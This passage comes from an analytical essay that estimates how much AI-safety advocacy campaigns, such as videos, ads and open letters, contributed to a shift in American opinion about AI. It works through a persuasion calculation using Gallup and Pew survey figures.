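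3. Out of every 100 people reached, 5 who would otherwise have answered differently came to think that AI does more harm than good, and still thought so when they filled in Gallup's survey. This number is a guess.

Five per cent of 10 million is 500,000 people, or about 0.2 points of national opinion. That is about a fortieth of the change.

The guess in the third step is the weakest part, so it helps to try an absurdly high number. The chatbot's users put themselves nearly halfway towards a complete change of mind. Suppose that this was accurate, that it applied to videos, and that it meant half of all viewers changed their answer. Suppose also that the audience was much larger, with each of the 40 million views coming from a different American adult.

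| People who change their answer | 10 million adults reached | 40 million adults reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 0.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50 in 100 | 1.9 points | 7.4 points |

Only the combination of both extremes comes close to 8 points. I wouldn't put much weight on any single cell, but the videos would have to be implausibly persuasive to have directly caused most of the change.

The calculation leaves out everything that happened after someone watched. If each person who changed their answer persuaded two others, 0.2 points would become 0.6. A video might also prompt a newspaper story or a senator's speech that reached far more people than the video. The calculation also leaves out the research and training that donors spent most of their money on, which may have influenced the public through experts.

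Later campaigns could be much bigger. At 10 to 50 cents per click, 22 million clicks would cost $2.2 million to $11 million, which several donors could easily afford. The price would probably rise once the most curious people had clicked, and clicking on an ad doesn't mean someone has changed their mind. But the reason to doubt that advertising caused the shift of 2026 is that too few people had seen it, which may not be true of the next shift.

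### General unease and fear of extinction

Advocacy probably explains only a small part of Americans' general unease about AI. Even a generous reading of the calculation leaves most of Gallup's 8 points to other causes, and AI safety donors had mostly ignored the worries that grew sharply in Pew's October survey. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the polls disagree about when opinion moved, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, found mixed evidence on whether attitudes were changing. Still, ordinary worries can account for much of the unease. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), majorities thought AI would put their personal information at risk.

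Fear of extinction is different because people don't get it from direct experience, such as a higher electricity bill. Some will have got it from films. But the belief that serious scientists share the fear spread largely through open letters, interviews and books, and people in the AI safety movement organised or wrote many of these. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also show that such messages can raise this fear. Advocacy, if it includes unpaid warnings such as Hinton's, could therefore explain much of it.

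The share of public concern that depends on paid promotion is much harder to estimate. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of the technology, and reporters would have covered them without grant funding. But donors paid for the organisations that drafted the letters and kept making the argument until events drew public attention to it. How much the fear has grown since then is also uncertain, because polls word their questions so differently. Asking a random sample the same plain question about extinction every year since 2015 would have cost less than many of the campaigns, and the results would now be far more useful for judging those campaigns than the existing polls are.
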